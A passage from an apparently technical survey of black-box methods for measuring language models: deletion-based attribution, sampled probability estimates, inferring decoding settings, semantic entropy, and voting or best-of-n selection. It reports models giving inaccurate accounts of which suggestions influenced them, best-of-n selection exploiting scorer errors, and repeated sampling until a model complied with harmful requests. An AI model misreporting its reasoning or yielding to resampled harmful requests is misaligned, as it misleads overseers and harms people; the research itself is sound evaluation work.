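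Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the average effect of deleting up to 20% of the prompt's tokens in order of importance. They compared their linear fit, a Shapley method limited to nearby units, leave-one-out and PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that groups neighbouring tokens. Higher numbers mean a larger effect, and only numbers in the same row are comparable:

| Task and model | Linear fit | Local Shapley | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
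|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

The linear fit did best or tied for best in four of the five rows, but its advantage over leave-one-out was often small. For Flan-UL2, which returned only text, the researchers used the same text-based score to find the important units and to measure the effect of deleting them. The Flan-UL2 rows therefore don't show whether the deletions lowered the probability the model assigned to its answer.

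Some evaluations use other standards. *MaxShapley* (2025) compares less compute-intensive attributions with full Shapley values and with sources chosen by people. The first comparison measures the approximation error, and the second measures whether the attribution looks reasonable. Neither replaces deleting the source and checking whether the answer changes.

### Removal compared with the model's own account

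Asking the model to report what it relied on takes only one query. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reports from 11 frontier models were accurate. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the model had to end its reply by naming any information it had relied on. The researchers then asked the question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not adopted it, or had adopted it but gave the same answer in at least three of the repeats. They left out the remaining cases.

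Each model's score was the average of how often it named an influential suggestion and how often it correctly left out a non-influential one. Guessing would score 0.50, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, so its naming a suggestion was only weak evidence that the suggestion had influenced it. GPT-5.5 named 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

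Removing the suggestion is the better test here, but with only four samples it can mislabel an uncertain answer. Suppose a user suggests B in the running example and the suggestion has no effect. The model still answers B 30% of the time, and in 65% of those cases it gives B at most once in four further samples without the suggestion. The test would therefore label the suggestion influential about 20% of the time. If B's probability were 3% instead of 30%, this error would occur about 3% of the time. Annotators who reviewed 100 of the study's labels questioned eight.

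Zhou and colleagues also used the results of removing parts of the prompt to train models to report what their answers depend on. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on a smaller test from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on user suggestions alone made its statements about search-tool results less accurate, and the score for those statements fell from 0.72 to 0.53. The training requires access to the weights, so outside users benefit only if the provider does it.

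### Deletions can create unnatural prompts

Deleting a sentence may leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to, and deleting a word may make the text ungrammatical. The model's answer may then change because the prompt is broken, even if the answer didn't depend on the deleted information. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that ordinary models were much more sensitive to some ways of removing text than to others. Its remedy was to train the model on prompts with missing parts, which an outside user cannot do.

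*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) points out that replacing a unit with a neutral placeholder can also produce text unlike anything the model normally sees, and describes averaging over several sampled replacements as an alternative. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by keeping the token's position but allowing it to be any token in the vocabulary, which requires the model's probabilities. *Noiser* (2025) adds a limited amount of noise instead of deleting anything, but a user who can only send words can't do this because text is discrete.

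A text-only user can still replace a sentence with several plausible alternatives and check whether the results agree with those from deletion. The problem may also be less serious than it sounds. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that filling gaps with words chosen by a language model had no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, removing the suggestion left an ordinary question.

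### Scores depend on how the user divides the prompt

The two redundant sentences in the earlier example each have a Shapley value of 1/2. If the user treats the second sentence as two separate halves, neither of which is useful alone, the first sentence's value rises to 2/3 and each half gets 1/6. The second sentence's total share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither the prompt nor the model has changed.

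Monteiro Paes and colleagues score whole sentences first and then divide only the most important ones into phrases or words. This uses fewer queries and lets the user see whether a result holds at both levels, but it doesn't make one way of dividing the prompt correct. A sensible choice is the unit the user could act on, such as a document they might remove from a search index.

### Dependence on the input is not the internal computation

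Two models can compute their answers differently even if every deletion from the prompt affects them in the same way. Models with similar internals can also respond differently to deletions. Chlenski and colleagues compared attention, the weights that control how much a model draws on each earlier token. Between open models, average attention had a median r^2 of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's deletion effects.

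A user can test directly whether a particular document changed a decision by removing the document, without knowing the mechanism. If the decision stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the document had no influence, because information can reinforce an answer without changing it, as Zhou and colleagues note. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to separate what comes from the context from what the model learned in training. Its method adds up all positive leave-one-out effects and credits a unit if its share of the total is at least 1/k, where k is the number of units. Otherwise it credits mainly what the model learned in training. In the three-sentence example, only the third sentence passes, with 46%. But whenever any effect is positive, however small, the largest share is at least 1/k, so some unit always gets credit.

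The method also needs log-probabilities. If only the greedy text is available, a sentence that raises A's margin from 0.51 to 5 looks the same as one that has no effect, because the output is A in both cases.

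## Estimating probabilities from repeated samples

If the service samples at random, each repeat of a query is a new draw from the model's output distribution, so the user can estimate an answer's probability from how often it comes up. Repeating a truly deterministic query adds no information. The draws must be independent, so the user should send separate requests or ask for several samples in one request. Asking again within the same conversation puts the earlier answers into the prompt, which changes the probabilities.

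### The error of an estimated probability

If an answer comes up c times in n draws, its estimated probability is c/n. The standard error of this estimate is

sqrt(p(1 - p)/n)

where p is the true probability. After 100 draws in the running example:

| Answer | True probability | Standard error | Error relative to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.050 | 10% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.046 | 15% |
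| C | 0.15 | 0.036 | 24% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.022 | 44% |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so 100 draws narrow A's probability only to between about 0.40 and 0.60. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. The order of the top answers is easier to establish, since B comes up more often than A in only about 1% of sets of 100 draws.

### The error of an estimated margin

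At temperature 1, the estimated margin of A over B is the logarithm of A's count divided by B's. A small error in an estimated probability changes its logarithm by about that error divided by p, so the variance of the logarithm is about (1 - p)/(np). The two estimates are also negatively correlated, because a draw that returns A can't return B. This adds 2/n to the variance of the difference between the logarithms:

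(1 - p_A)/(n p_A) + (1 - p_B)/(n p_B) + 2/n = (1/p_A + 1/p_B)/n

The standard error of the margin is therefore

sqrt((1/p_A + 1/p_B)/n)

With 100 draws, the estimated margin of 0.51 has a standard error of 0.23. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 53,000 draws, whereas the search with a logit bias needed ten queries for similar precision. The standard error depends mostly on the rarer of the two answers, so estimating the margin of A over D with the same precision takes 220,000 draws.

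A user of a reasoning model that offers no greedy decoding has to pay for repeated samples. At the prices given earlier and 500 reasoning tokens per call, 53,000 answers would cost about $270 from GPT-6.2 Sol and $1,070 from GPT-6.2 Astra.

D never comes up in 36% of sets of 20 draws, and its estimated margin is then infinite. Adding 0.5 to every count keeps the estimate finite, but the result then depends heavily on the amount added.

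A higher temperature can make rare answers easier to measure. Suppose an answer X competes only with A and has a probability of 0.001, giving it a margin of 6.9. Estimating this margin with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 draws at temperature 1. At temperature 2, X comes up in 3% of draws, and about 13,500 draws are enough, even though the user must double the measured log ratio and its error to get the margin. For D, which is already fairly common, the same change doubles the number of draws needed. A higher temperature also increases the probabilities of the thousands of other tokens in a real vocabulary.

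*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) discusses when samples can replace approximate logits. One case is sampling at high temperature. Another is a model whose logits stay within a fixed range, which guarantees every token a minimum probability. That minimum can be tiny, about 1 in 2 billion for logits between -5 and 5 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

### How many draws does a rare output need?

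The chance that n draws all miss an output of probability p is

(1 - p)^n

For a 95% chance of seeing an output at least once, you need 59 draws if its probability is 0.05 and about 3,000 if its probability is 0.001. As a rule of thumb, an output with a small probability p takes about 3/p draws. Conversely, if an output is absent from n draws, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

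Estimating an output's probability takes more draws than seeing the output once. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 300 draws are enough to detect an output with a probability of 0.01, but they needed thousands to estimate that probability accurately. For a probability of 0.001, they estimate that about 100,000 draws are needed. The output would appear about 100 times in those draws, giving a standard error of 10% of the probability.

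### Searching for rare outputs with logits

Cooper and colleagues studied how likely a model is, given the start of a passage from its training data, to continue with the original wording or something close to it. One pass through the model gives the probability of each token in the original continuation, and multiplying these gives the probability of the exact wording. The total probability of near copies is harder to compute because there are so many. With a 50-token continuation and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, over a trillion versions differ from the original by at most two substituted tokens.

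Their method is a form of beam search, which follows several promising texts at once:

1. Extend each partial text by its 40 most probable next tokens, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.
2. Keep the 20 most probable results and repeat.
3. After the last token, add up the probabilities of all the texts found that are close enough to the original.

Every probability in the sum is exact and belongs to a different text, so the total is a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of a near copy. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 7B, the limit was about 0.01, which was 89% of the average estimate from 10,000 random draws. Calculating it took about as much computation as 20 random draws, which produced no near copies.

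For another *Gatsby* passage, Llama 1 13B gave the exact wording a probability of 0.143, so it would reproduce the passage about once in seven attempts. A greedy test would have missed this because the greedy continuation was a near copy with a slightly higher probability, 0.148. The exact wording, this near copy and a third version had a combined probability of at least 0.358. Across Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% exactly with a probability of at least 0.001, and 2.57% when near copies were counted.

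The method works well here because a memorised passage concentrates probability on a few texts. If harmful answers had a combined probability of 0.01 spread over millions of wordings, a search that keeps 20 texts would find almost none of that probability. The user also needs the 40 highest token probabilities after any text they choose, but OpenAI reports at most 20.

### Reaching rare behaviour in stages

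Another approach divides a rare event into less rare steps. Suppose a text must go through six stages to end in some failure, and a tenth of the texts that start each stage complete it, so one text in a million fails. The user generates a few hundred partial texts, copies those that complete the first stage, continues the copies independently, and repeats this for each later stage. Multiplying the six estimated fractions, each about 0.1, estimates the final probability without millions of draws.

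The difficulty is recognising which partial texts are likely to lead to the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling produces only one example per 1/p draws, so training a second model to recognise them is also a rare-event problem. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this training by using the model's internal representations to decide which partial texts get more of the sampling budget. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling, but their method needs representations that an outside user can't see.

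*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses stages without internal access to estimate a different probability, which is how often a random prompt produces an extreme response, such as a very long or repetitive one. Each stage raises the severity threshold so that about a tenth of responses pass. The method works even under greedy decoding because the randomness comes from the prompts. It requires an outcome with degrees of severity, which a one-letter answer such as D lacks.

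A user can also extrapolate to estimate the probability of events they haven't seen. If 10% of responses exceed 1,000 tokens, 1% exceed 2,000 and 0.1% exceed 3,000, continuing the pattern predicts that 0.001% exceed 5,000. The prediction fails if the pattern changes beyond the observed range. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2025 forecasting method as suited to anticipating when rare failures might appear at scale, while its own method estimates the probability of a particular rare event. That method uses the model's activations, so it isn't available to outside users either.

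### What cut-offs and temperature hide

Many services discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the running example:

| Decoder setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
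| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 3 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling preserves the ratio of A to B, so a cut-off doesn't affect their margin. But with either cut-off, D never appears. After 3,000 draws without D, the user can conclude that the decoder returns it less than once in 1,000 draws, even though the model gives it a probability of 0.05.

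A removed token can't have been more probable than any token that remained. If the user knows that k is 3, D's probability is at most C's. If the user knows that top-p is 0.9 and the temperature is 1, the removed tokens have a combined probability of at most 0.1. Without such information, an unseen answer could be nearly as probable as C or extremely improbable.

With or without a cut-off, a user who doesn't know the temperature can recover only the relative sizes of the margins. The user could work out the temperature by adding a known logit bias, just as they could work out the noise scale of rephrasings. If a bias of 1 on B raises its log odds relative to A by 2, the temperature is 0.5.

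### Inferring the decoding settings

Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) also used samples to work out these settings in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*. They used prompts that should make many words about equally likely, such as a list of randomly chosen nouns, and counted how many different words came back. The count approaches k for every such prompt under top-k but varies with the prompt under top-p, so comparing prompts also shows which of the two methods the service uses. If 40 words are equally likely, seeing all of them takes about 171 draws on average.

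The method was tested on simulated services with k chosen at random between 1 and 500. For GPT-2 XL, the estimate of k was exactly right in 44% of cases and within 5 of the true value in 80%. For BLOOM-3B, it was never exactly right but was within 5 in 71% of cases.

Estimating a service's top-p setting, p, requires a similar model whose probabilities are known. If the service returns only seven different months, and the similar model gives the seven most likely months a combined probability of 0.8, then p is about 0.8. Using four prompts of this kind, researchers estimated that ChatGPT's p was between 0.74 and 0.86 in the winter of 2022–23, but they could not verify this.

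When repeatedly asked to report the roll of a 20-sided die, ChatGPT gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. A cut-off could explain this, but the model may instead have given the missing numbers very low probabilities.

A model's draws can poorly match the distribution a prompt asks for. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to output a 0 or a 1, using 101 different probabilities of a 1 and 100 draws for each. When the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, the frequency of 1s from Llama 3.1 70B differed from it by 0.25 on average. Stating both probabilities reduced the average difference to 0.12. Sampling error alone would account for only about 0.03. The frequencies estimate the model's output probabilities under that prompt, which may differ from the probabilities the prompt describes.

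*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows the model's probabilities before decoding, for instance because a company has built its service on a known model. The attacker can then calculate the temperature, T, from two tokens, A and B. If the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's is 0.51 before decoding, and the log of their observed ratio is 1.02, T is 0.51/1.02, or 0.5. A cut-off raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens. At temperature 1, if A's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.526, the decoder kept tokens with a combined probability of 0.50/0.526, or 0.95.

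They identified the type of decoding with almost perfect accuracy and estimated its settings closely, at a cost of $0.80 to $40 for four versions of GPT-3. They ran all of these tests on decoders they had set up themselves. They also tested a defence that shifted the inferred temperature and top-p values by 0.1 on average.

Ippolito and colleagues list several ways a service could cause such tests to misidentify its decoding method. If the service caches answers or reuses random seeds, it appears to use greedy decoding. If it sends each request to one of several models, all using greedy decoding, it can appear to use top-k sampling. Caching also invalidates ordinary frequency estimates, because the repeated answers are not new draws.

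### Grouping answers by meaning

A longer answer can be worded in several ways, and counting identical strings splits its probability among them. Suppose ten draws give "New York" four times, "NYC" twice, "It was New York City" once and "Boston" three times. The most common string, "New York", has a frequency of 0.4, but the three wordings with that meaning have a combined frequency of 0.7.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, a separate language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and answers that imply each other go into the same group. If group k contains a share p_k of the answers, then

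H = - sum_k p_k log(p_k)

This is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and the logarithm of the number of answers if they all differ in meaning. In the New York example it is 0.61, while the entropy of the four strings is 1.28.

The entropy estimate tends to be too low with few draws. In the running example, the true entropy is 1.14, but ten draws would give about 0.99 on average because they often miss C or D.

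Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings across repeated samples and is used to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can detect some hallucinations, including on questions unlike those seen before. It detects confabulations, which are made-up answers that change from one sample to the next. In the tests by Sam and colleagues described earlier, the spread of meanings was clearly better than chance in only one of four combinations of model and task.

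Later work has focused on wrong answers that don't vary. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) studied hallucinations in seven datasets and found that all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 39% of hallucinations on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and 99% on financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, so it can't distinguish them from correct answers that don't vary. These results contradict *HalluScan*, which treats low entropy as a sign that an answer is factually grounded.

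More draws would help only if the model's answers vary. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 appears in all ten draws 35% of the time, and 100 draws would almost certainly reveal alternatives. If its probability is 0.9999, all 100 draws would still be the same 99% of the time. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) attributes such confident errors to false information the model learned in training, and says its method may miss them too.

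Token probabilities help somewhat to detect hallucinations when all the sampled answers agree. In these cases, *From Tokens to Semantics* found that median token uncertainty was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations had lower uncertainty than the median correct answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) replaces entropy with a score computed from logits and reports an AUROC more than 13% higher on average where semantic entropy is low. Where semantic entropy is exactly zero, it has an AUROC of 0.5, so the improvement there is over random guessing.

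Applying the method to single claims can also cause errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 answers, sorts them by whether they support, contradict or are neutral towards a claim, and calculates the entropy across the three groups. The entropy is zero if all 25 answers support the claim, but also if all 25 contradict it, so a user would also need to check which group the answers fall into.

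### How well do sampled estimates track true probabilities?

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared sampled estimates directly with true logprobs. They took texts from the training data of OLMo-7B, gave the model the first 16 tokens of each, and counted how often it produced the correct next token. They then ranked the texts by this frequency and by the true logprob:

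| Draws per text | Rank correlation with true logprobs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.92 |

These correlations are high because some texts are far more predictable than others. They don't mean that the individual estimates are accurate. With one draw, every estimate is 0 or 1, so the estimate for an answer with a true probability of 0.50 is always off by 0.50. With 16 draws, the standard error of that estimate is still 0.125.

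A ranking was enough to test whether one model derives from another. Models tend to give higher probabilities to examples from late in their training, so a correlation between these probabilities and the training order is evidence of a shared origin. The result was significant even with one draw per text, because the test combined three million texts. Going from 4 to 16 draws per text didn't strengthen the result.

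*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates the probabilities of the particular words in a text to test whether a model was trained on it. With only 10 to 100 samples per word, many of the exact words never came up, so the method gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. For example, sampling "car" counts towards "automobile".

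With ten draws per word on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the method identified 42% of training texts on average at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of other texts. But with partial credit, the method scores a group of related words, so it can't provide the margin between two of them.

### Samples compared with logits in theory

Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, calculate how many queries a user needs to measure the difference between two models. They use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of all possible outputs. For Model 1 and Model 2 from the section on deterministic answers, this is

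(0.47 + 0.299 + 0.141 + 0.03)/2 = 0.47

A user with access to both models' logits can estimate the total variation distance between them by sampling texts from Model 1. For each text x, the user calculates 1 - P_2(x)/P_1(x), replaces negative values with 0, and averages the results. Text A gives 0, B gives 0.997, C gives 0.94 and D gives 0.6. Weighted by Model 1's probabilities, these values average 0.47. Because every value lies between 0 and 1, about 600 samples are enough to keep the error to at most 0.05 with 90% confidence, whatever the vocabulary size.

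For texts of n tokens, at most K possible tokens at each step and an error of ε, the number of queries grows as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Access | Best known method | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token per query | n^2 K/ε^2 | nK/ε^2 |
| All logits, exact | n/ε^2 | n/ε^2 |
| All logits, with relative noise σ | (n + n^2 σ^2)/ε^2 | (n + nσ^2)/ε^2 |

When n = 100 and K = 20, the best known methods need about 2,000 times as many queries with sampling as with exact logits, and any method needs at least about 20 times as many. Nobody knows whether the remaining factor of n, here 100, can be avoided.

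The noisy case matters because a busy server's logits vary with the batch. A single sampled token can be treated in the same framework, as a very noisy report of the probabilities that gives 1 for the token drawn and 0 for the rest. Its σ^2 is K - 1, or 3 in the running example. Price and colleagues measured the noise for five Qwen models and found σ^2 far below K, so even noisy logits are much more informative than samples. Repeating a noisy logit query helps because averaging removes the noise. With enough repeats, Price and colleagues could tell whether two software set-ups ran the same code or computed slightly different probabilities.

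These results assume that the user can supply any beginning of an answer and sample the next token. Services that generate hidden reasoning don't allow this and return only complete answers. From complete answers alone, even testing whether two distributions over n binary tokens are the same takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples in the worst case, or about 10^15 for n = 100.

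## Getting better answers from repeated samples

A user can also draw repeated samples to get a better answer than the model's default one. Suppose B is the correct answer in the running example. One sample at temperature 1 is correct with probability p = 0.30. The chance that at least one of n independent samples is correct, known as coverage, is

1 - (1 - p)^n

With ten samples, this is 0.97. But the user still has to pick one of the ten, and the chance that the selected answer is correct can be much lower. If the user takes the most common answer and breaks ties at random, more samples make the result worse:

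| Samples | At least one is B | The vote returns B | The vote returns A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The chance of selecting a correct answer is the coverage (the chance that the samples contain a correct answer) multiplied by the chance of selecting one when they do. For ten samples and a majority vote, that is 0.97 × 0.23 = 0.22. If a user could recognise the correct answer on sight, the second factor would be 1.

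Benchmarks report average coverage over many questions as pass@k, where k is the number of samples per question. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimated it by drawing N samples per question, counting the c correct ones, and calculating

1 - choose(N - c, k) / choose(N, k)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The result is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain a correct answer. If 3 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5, then 21 of the 252 possible sets contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 0.92. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into 1 - (1 - p)^5 gives 0.83, and this shortcut underestimates coverage on average.

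### When voting makes an error more certain

Researchers call majority voting over sampled answers self-consistency. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most probable final answer. If A were correct in the running example, ten samples would raise the user's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.74. The correct answer doesn't need a probability above one half. If it has probability 0.30 and seven wrong answers have 0.10 each, a vote over enough samples almost always selects it.

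Voting is most useful when the model reasons before it answers, because a vote adds up the support for each answer over many chains of reasoning, while greedy decoding follows only one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result in which voting over 40 chains, instead of using one, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On any question where a wrong answer is the most probable one, accuracy does not always rise with the number of samples, although the book states that it does.

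Voting over repeated samples lowers accuracy on many questions in hard benchmarks. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. A question counts as a loss however small the drop, even if accuracy only falls from 3% to 0%. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting gained more on the questions it helped than it lost on the others. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found the same pattern by difficulty, with voting helping on easy questions and proving neutral or harmful on hard ones.

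Agreement among samples doesn't reliably show when to trust the vote. Bahuguna found that on the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepts the vote if at least 75% of eight samples agree and otherwise draws 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always drawing 64, so it didn't prevent the errors, but it used 63% to 71% as many samples.

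Reasoning affects voting in two opposite ways. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning mode on and off, so the weights stay the same. It measures the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. In the running example, this chance is 0.56 because most wrong answers are A. If A, C and D split their combined probability of 0.70 equally, it would be 0.33, and B would win the vote.

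Reasoning raised this chance in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But reasoning also cut the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, where voting over eight samples recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy with or without reasoning.

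Giving confident samples more weight didn't help. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none did better than a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Four ways to select an answer

All the common methods start with n independent samples:

| Method | Steps after sampling | What it needs | How it fails |
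|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Extract the final answers, count the ones that match, return the most common | Answers short enough to match | The most common answer is wrong |
| Scoring by a model, or best-of-n | Have a model rate each answer, return the one with the highest score | A trained scorer or a model acting as judge | The scorer rates a wrong answer highest |
| Tests or proofs | Run each answer through the check, return one that passes | A check that a computer can carry out | The check accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one |
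| Closest to the others | Measure each answer's similarity to all the others, return the one with the highest total | A measure of similarity | Many samples share the same error |

Picking the answer closest to the others extends voting to outputs that rarely match exactly, such as summaries. The two methods are the same if similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, but they can differ with a graded measure. For example, if five samples estimate a quantity as 10, 11, 12, 40 and 40, a vote returns 40, while the answer with the smallest total distance to the others is 12. Choosing 12 is sensible for an estimate, but on an exam question with one exact answer, 10 and 11 are not evidence for 12.

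These methods require attempts that the user can discard. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file changes its environment, so the user can't run it four times and keep the best result. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models draft several plans for tasks in simulated apps and carry out only one. Average accuracy fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, but many runs of two models failed before carrying out any plan, so the result doesn't show whether comparing plans helps.

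### Selection that exploits a scorer's mistakes

A scorer can be right about almost every sample and still ruin the selection. Suppose it correctly ranks B above A and C, but mistakenly ranks D highest. Best-of-n returns B only if the samples include B and don't include D, which has probability

0.95^n - 0.65^n

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n returns B | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.006 |

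The scorer overrates an answer that makes up only 5% of samples, but a large set nearly always contains it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines this failure: beyond some number of samples (six in this example), true quality falls even though the average score of the selected answer keeps rising.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed it on GSM8K with a real scoring model: accuracy first rose with n and then fell. They also proved a limit on every selection method. For a target that always returns one particular answer, let K be 1 divided by that answer's probability, and let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error over the model's samples. In the worst case, the selected answer's expected quality falls short of the target's by at least

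(1/4) × sqrt(K × ε²)

for K of at least 16. If D were the correct answer, K would be 20, and a mean squared error of 0.01 would give a shortfall of 0.11. The rarer the correct answer, the more accurate the scorer has to be.

Their alternative to best-of-n limits how strongly a high score can influence the selection. In their tests, its accuracy did not fall as n grew. However, the user has to set the strength of that limit, and best-of-n can also avoid the decline if n is chosen well. In the example, stopping at six samples avoids it, but finding the best n requires questions with known answers.

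### Tests that wrong answers can pass

Suppose the four answers are programs, and both B and D pass the available tests although only B is correct. A user who resamples until a program passes gets B with probability 0.30/0.35, or 86%, and allowing more samples does not raise this limit. For a weaker model that produces B 10% of the time and D 5%, the limit is 67%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that, on two programming benchmarks, models with lower accuracy on a single sample also had more wrong programs that passed the tests. They conclude that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong one by resampling. When they treated a wrong program that passes as more harmful than no program, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

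Checks can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues tested solutions listed as correct in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, using the dataset's own tests. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one such solution failed. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution.

### How coverage grows with the number of samples

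The 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and established how far coverage can rise:

| Model and task | Coverage with few samples | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1 sample) | 56% (250) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.44% (10,000) |

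At the time, the best single-attempt score by any system on SWE-bench Lite was 43%. The 56% figure counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the grading tests. A developer without those tests would need another way to choose among the attempts.

On the MATH problems, which have no automatic check, the main difficulty was choosing the correct answer from the samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) approached 100%, but the largest improvement in accuracy from voting or a scoring model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting misses correct answers that appear only rarely, and the scoring model couldn't pick them out.

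For a single question, the failure rate (1 - p)^k shrinks exponentially. Average coverage over a benchmark improves far more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that it approximately follows a power law:

-log(average coverage) ≈ a × k^(-b)

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of p across questions. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

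integral from 0 to 1 of (1 - p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

After 99 attempts, 1% of questions on average remain unsolved. A question that a single attempt solves with probability p = 0.5 has about a 1 in 10^30 chance of being among them, so nearly all the remaining failures come from questions with p close to 0.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that coverage follows a power law with exponent b when the density of questions near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b-1), and, under mild conditions, only then. With an exponent of 1, doubling the attempts halves the failures. With an exponent of 0.5, halving them takes four times as many attempts. The result also explains why failures fell faster than any power law when researchers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests. Every request succeeded within the sampling budget, and there was no group of nearly impossible ones.

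A user can therefore forecast coverage for any k by estimating the distribution of p from a modest number of samples per question, instead of extending the coverage curve. On synthetic data, this method reduced the relative error in b by about a factor of ten.

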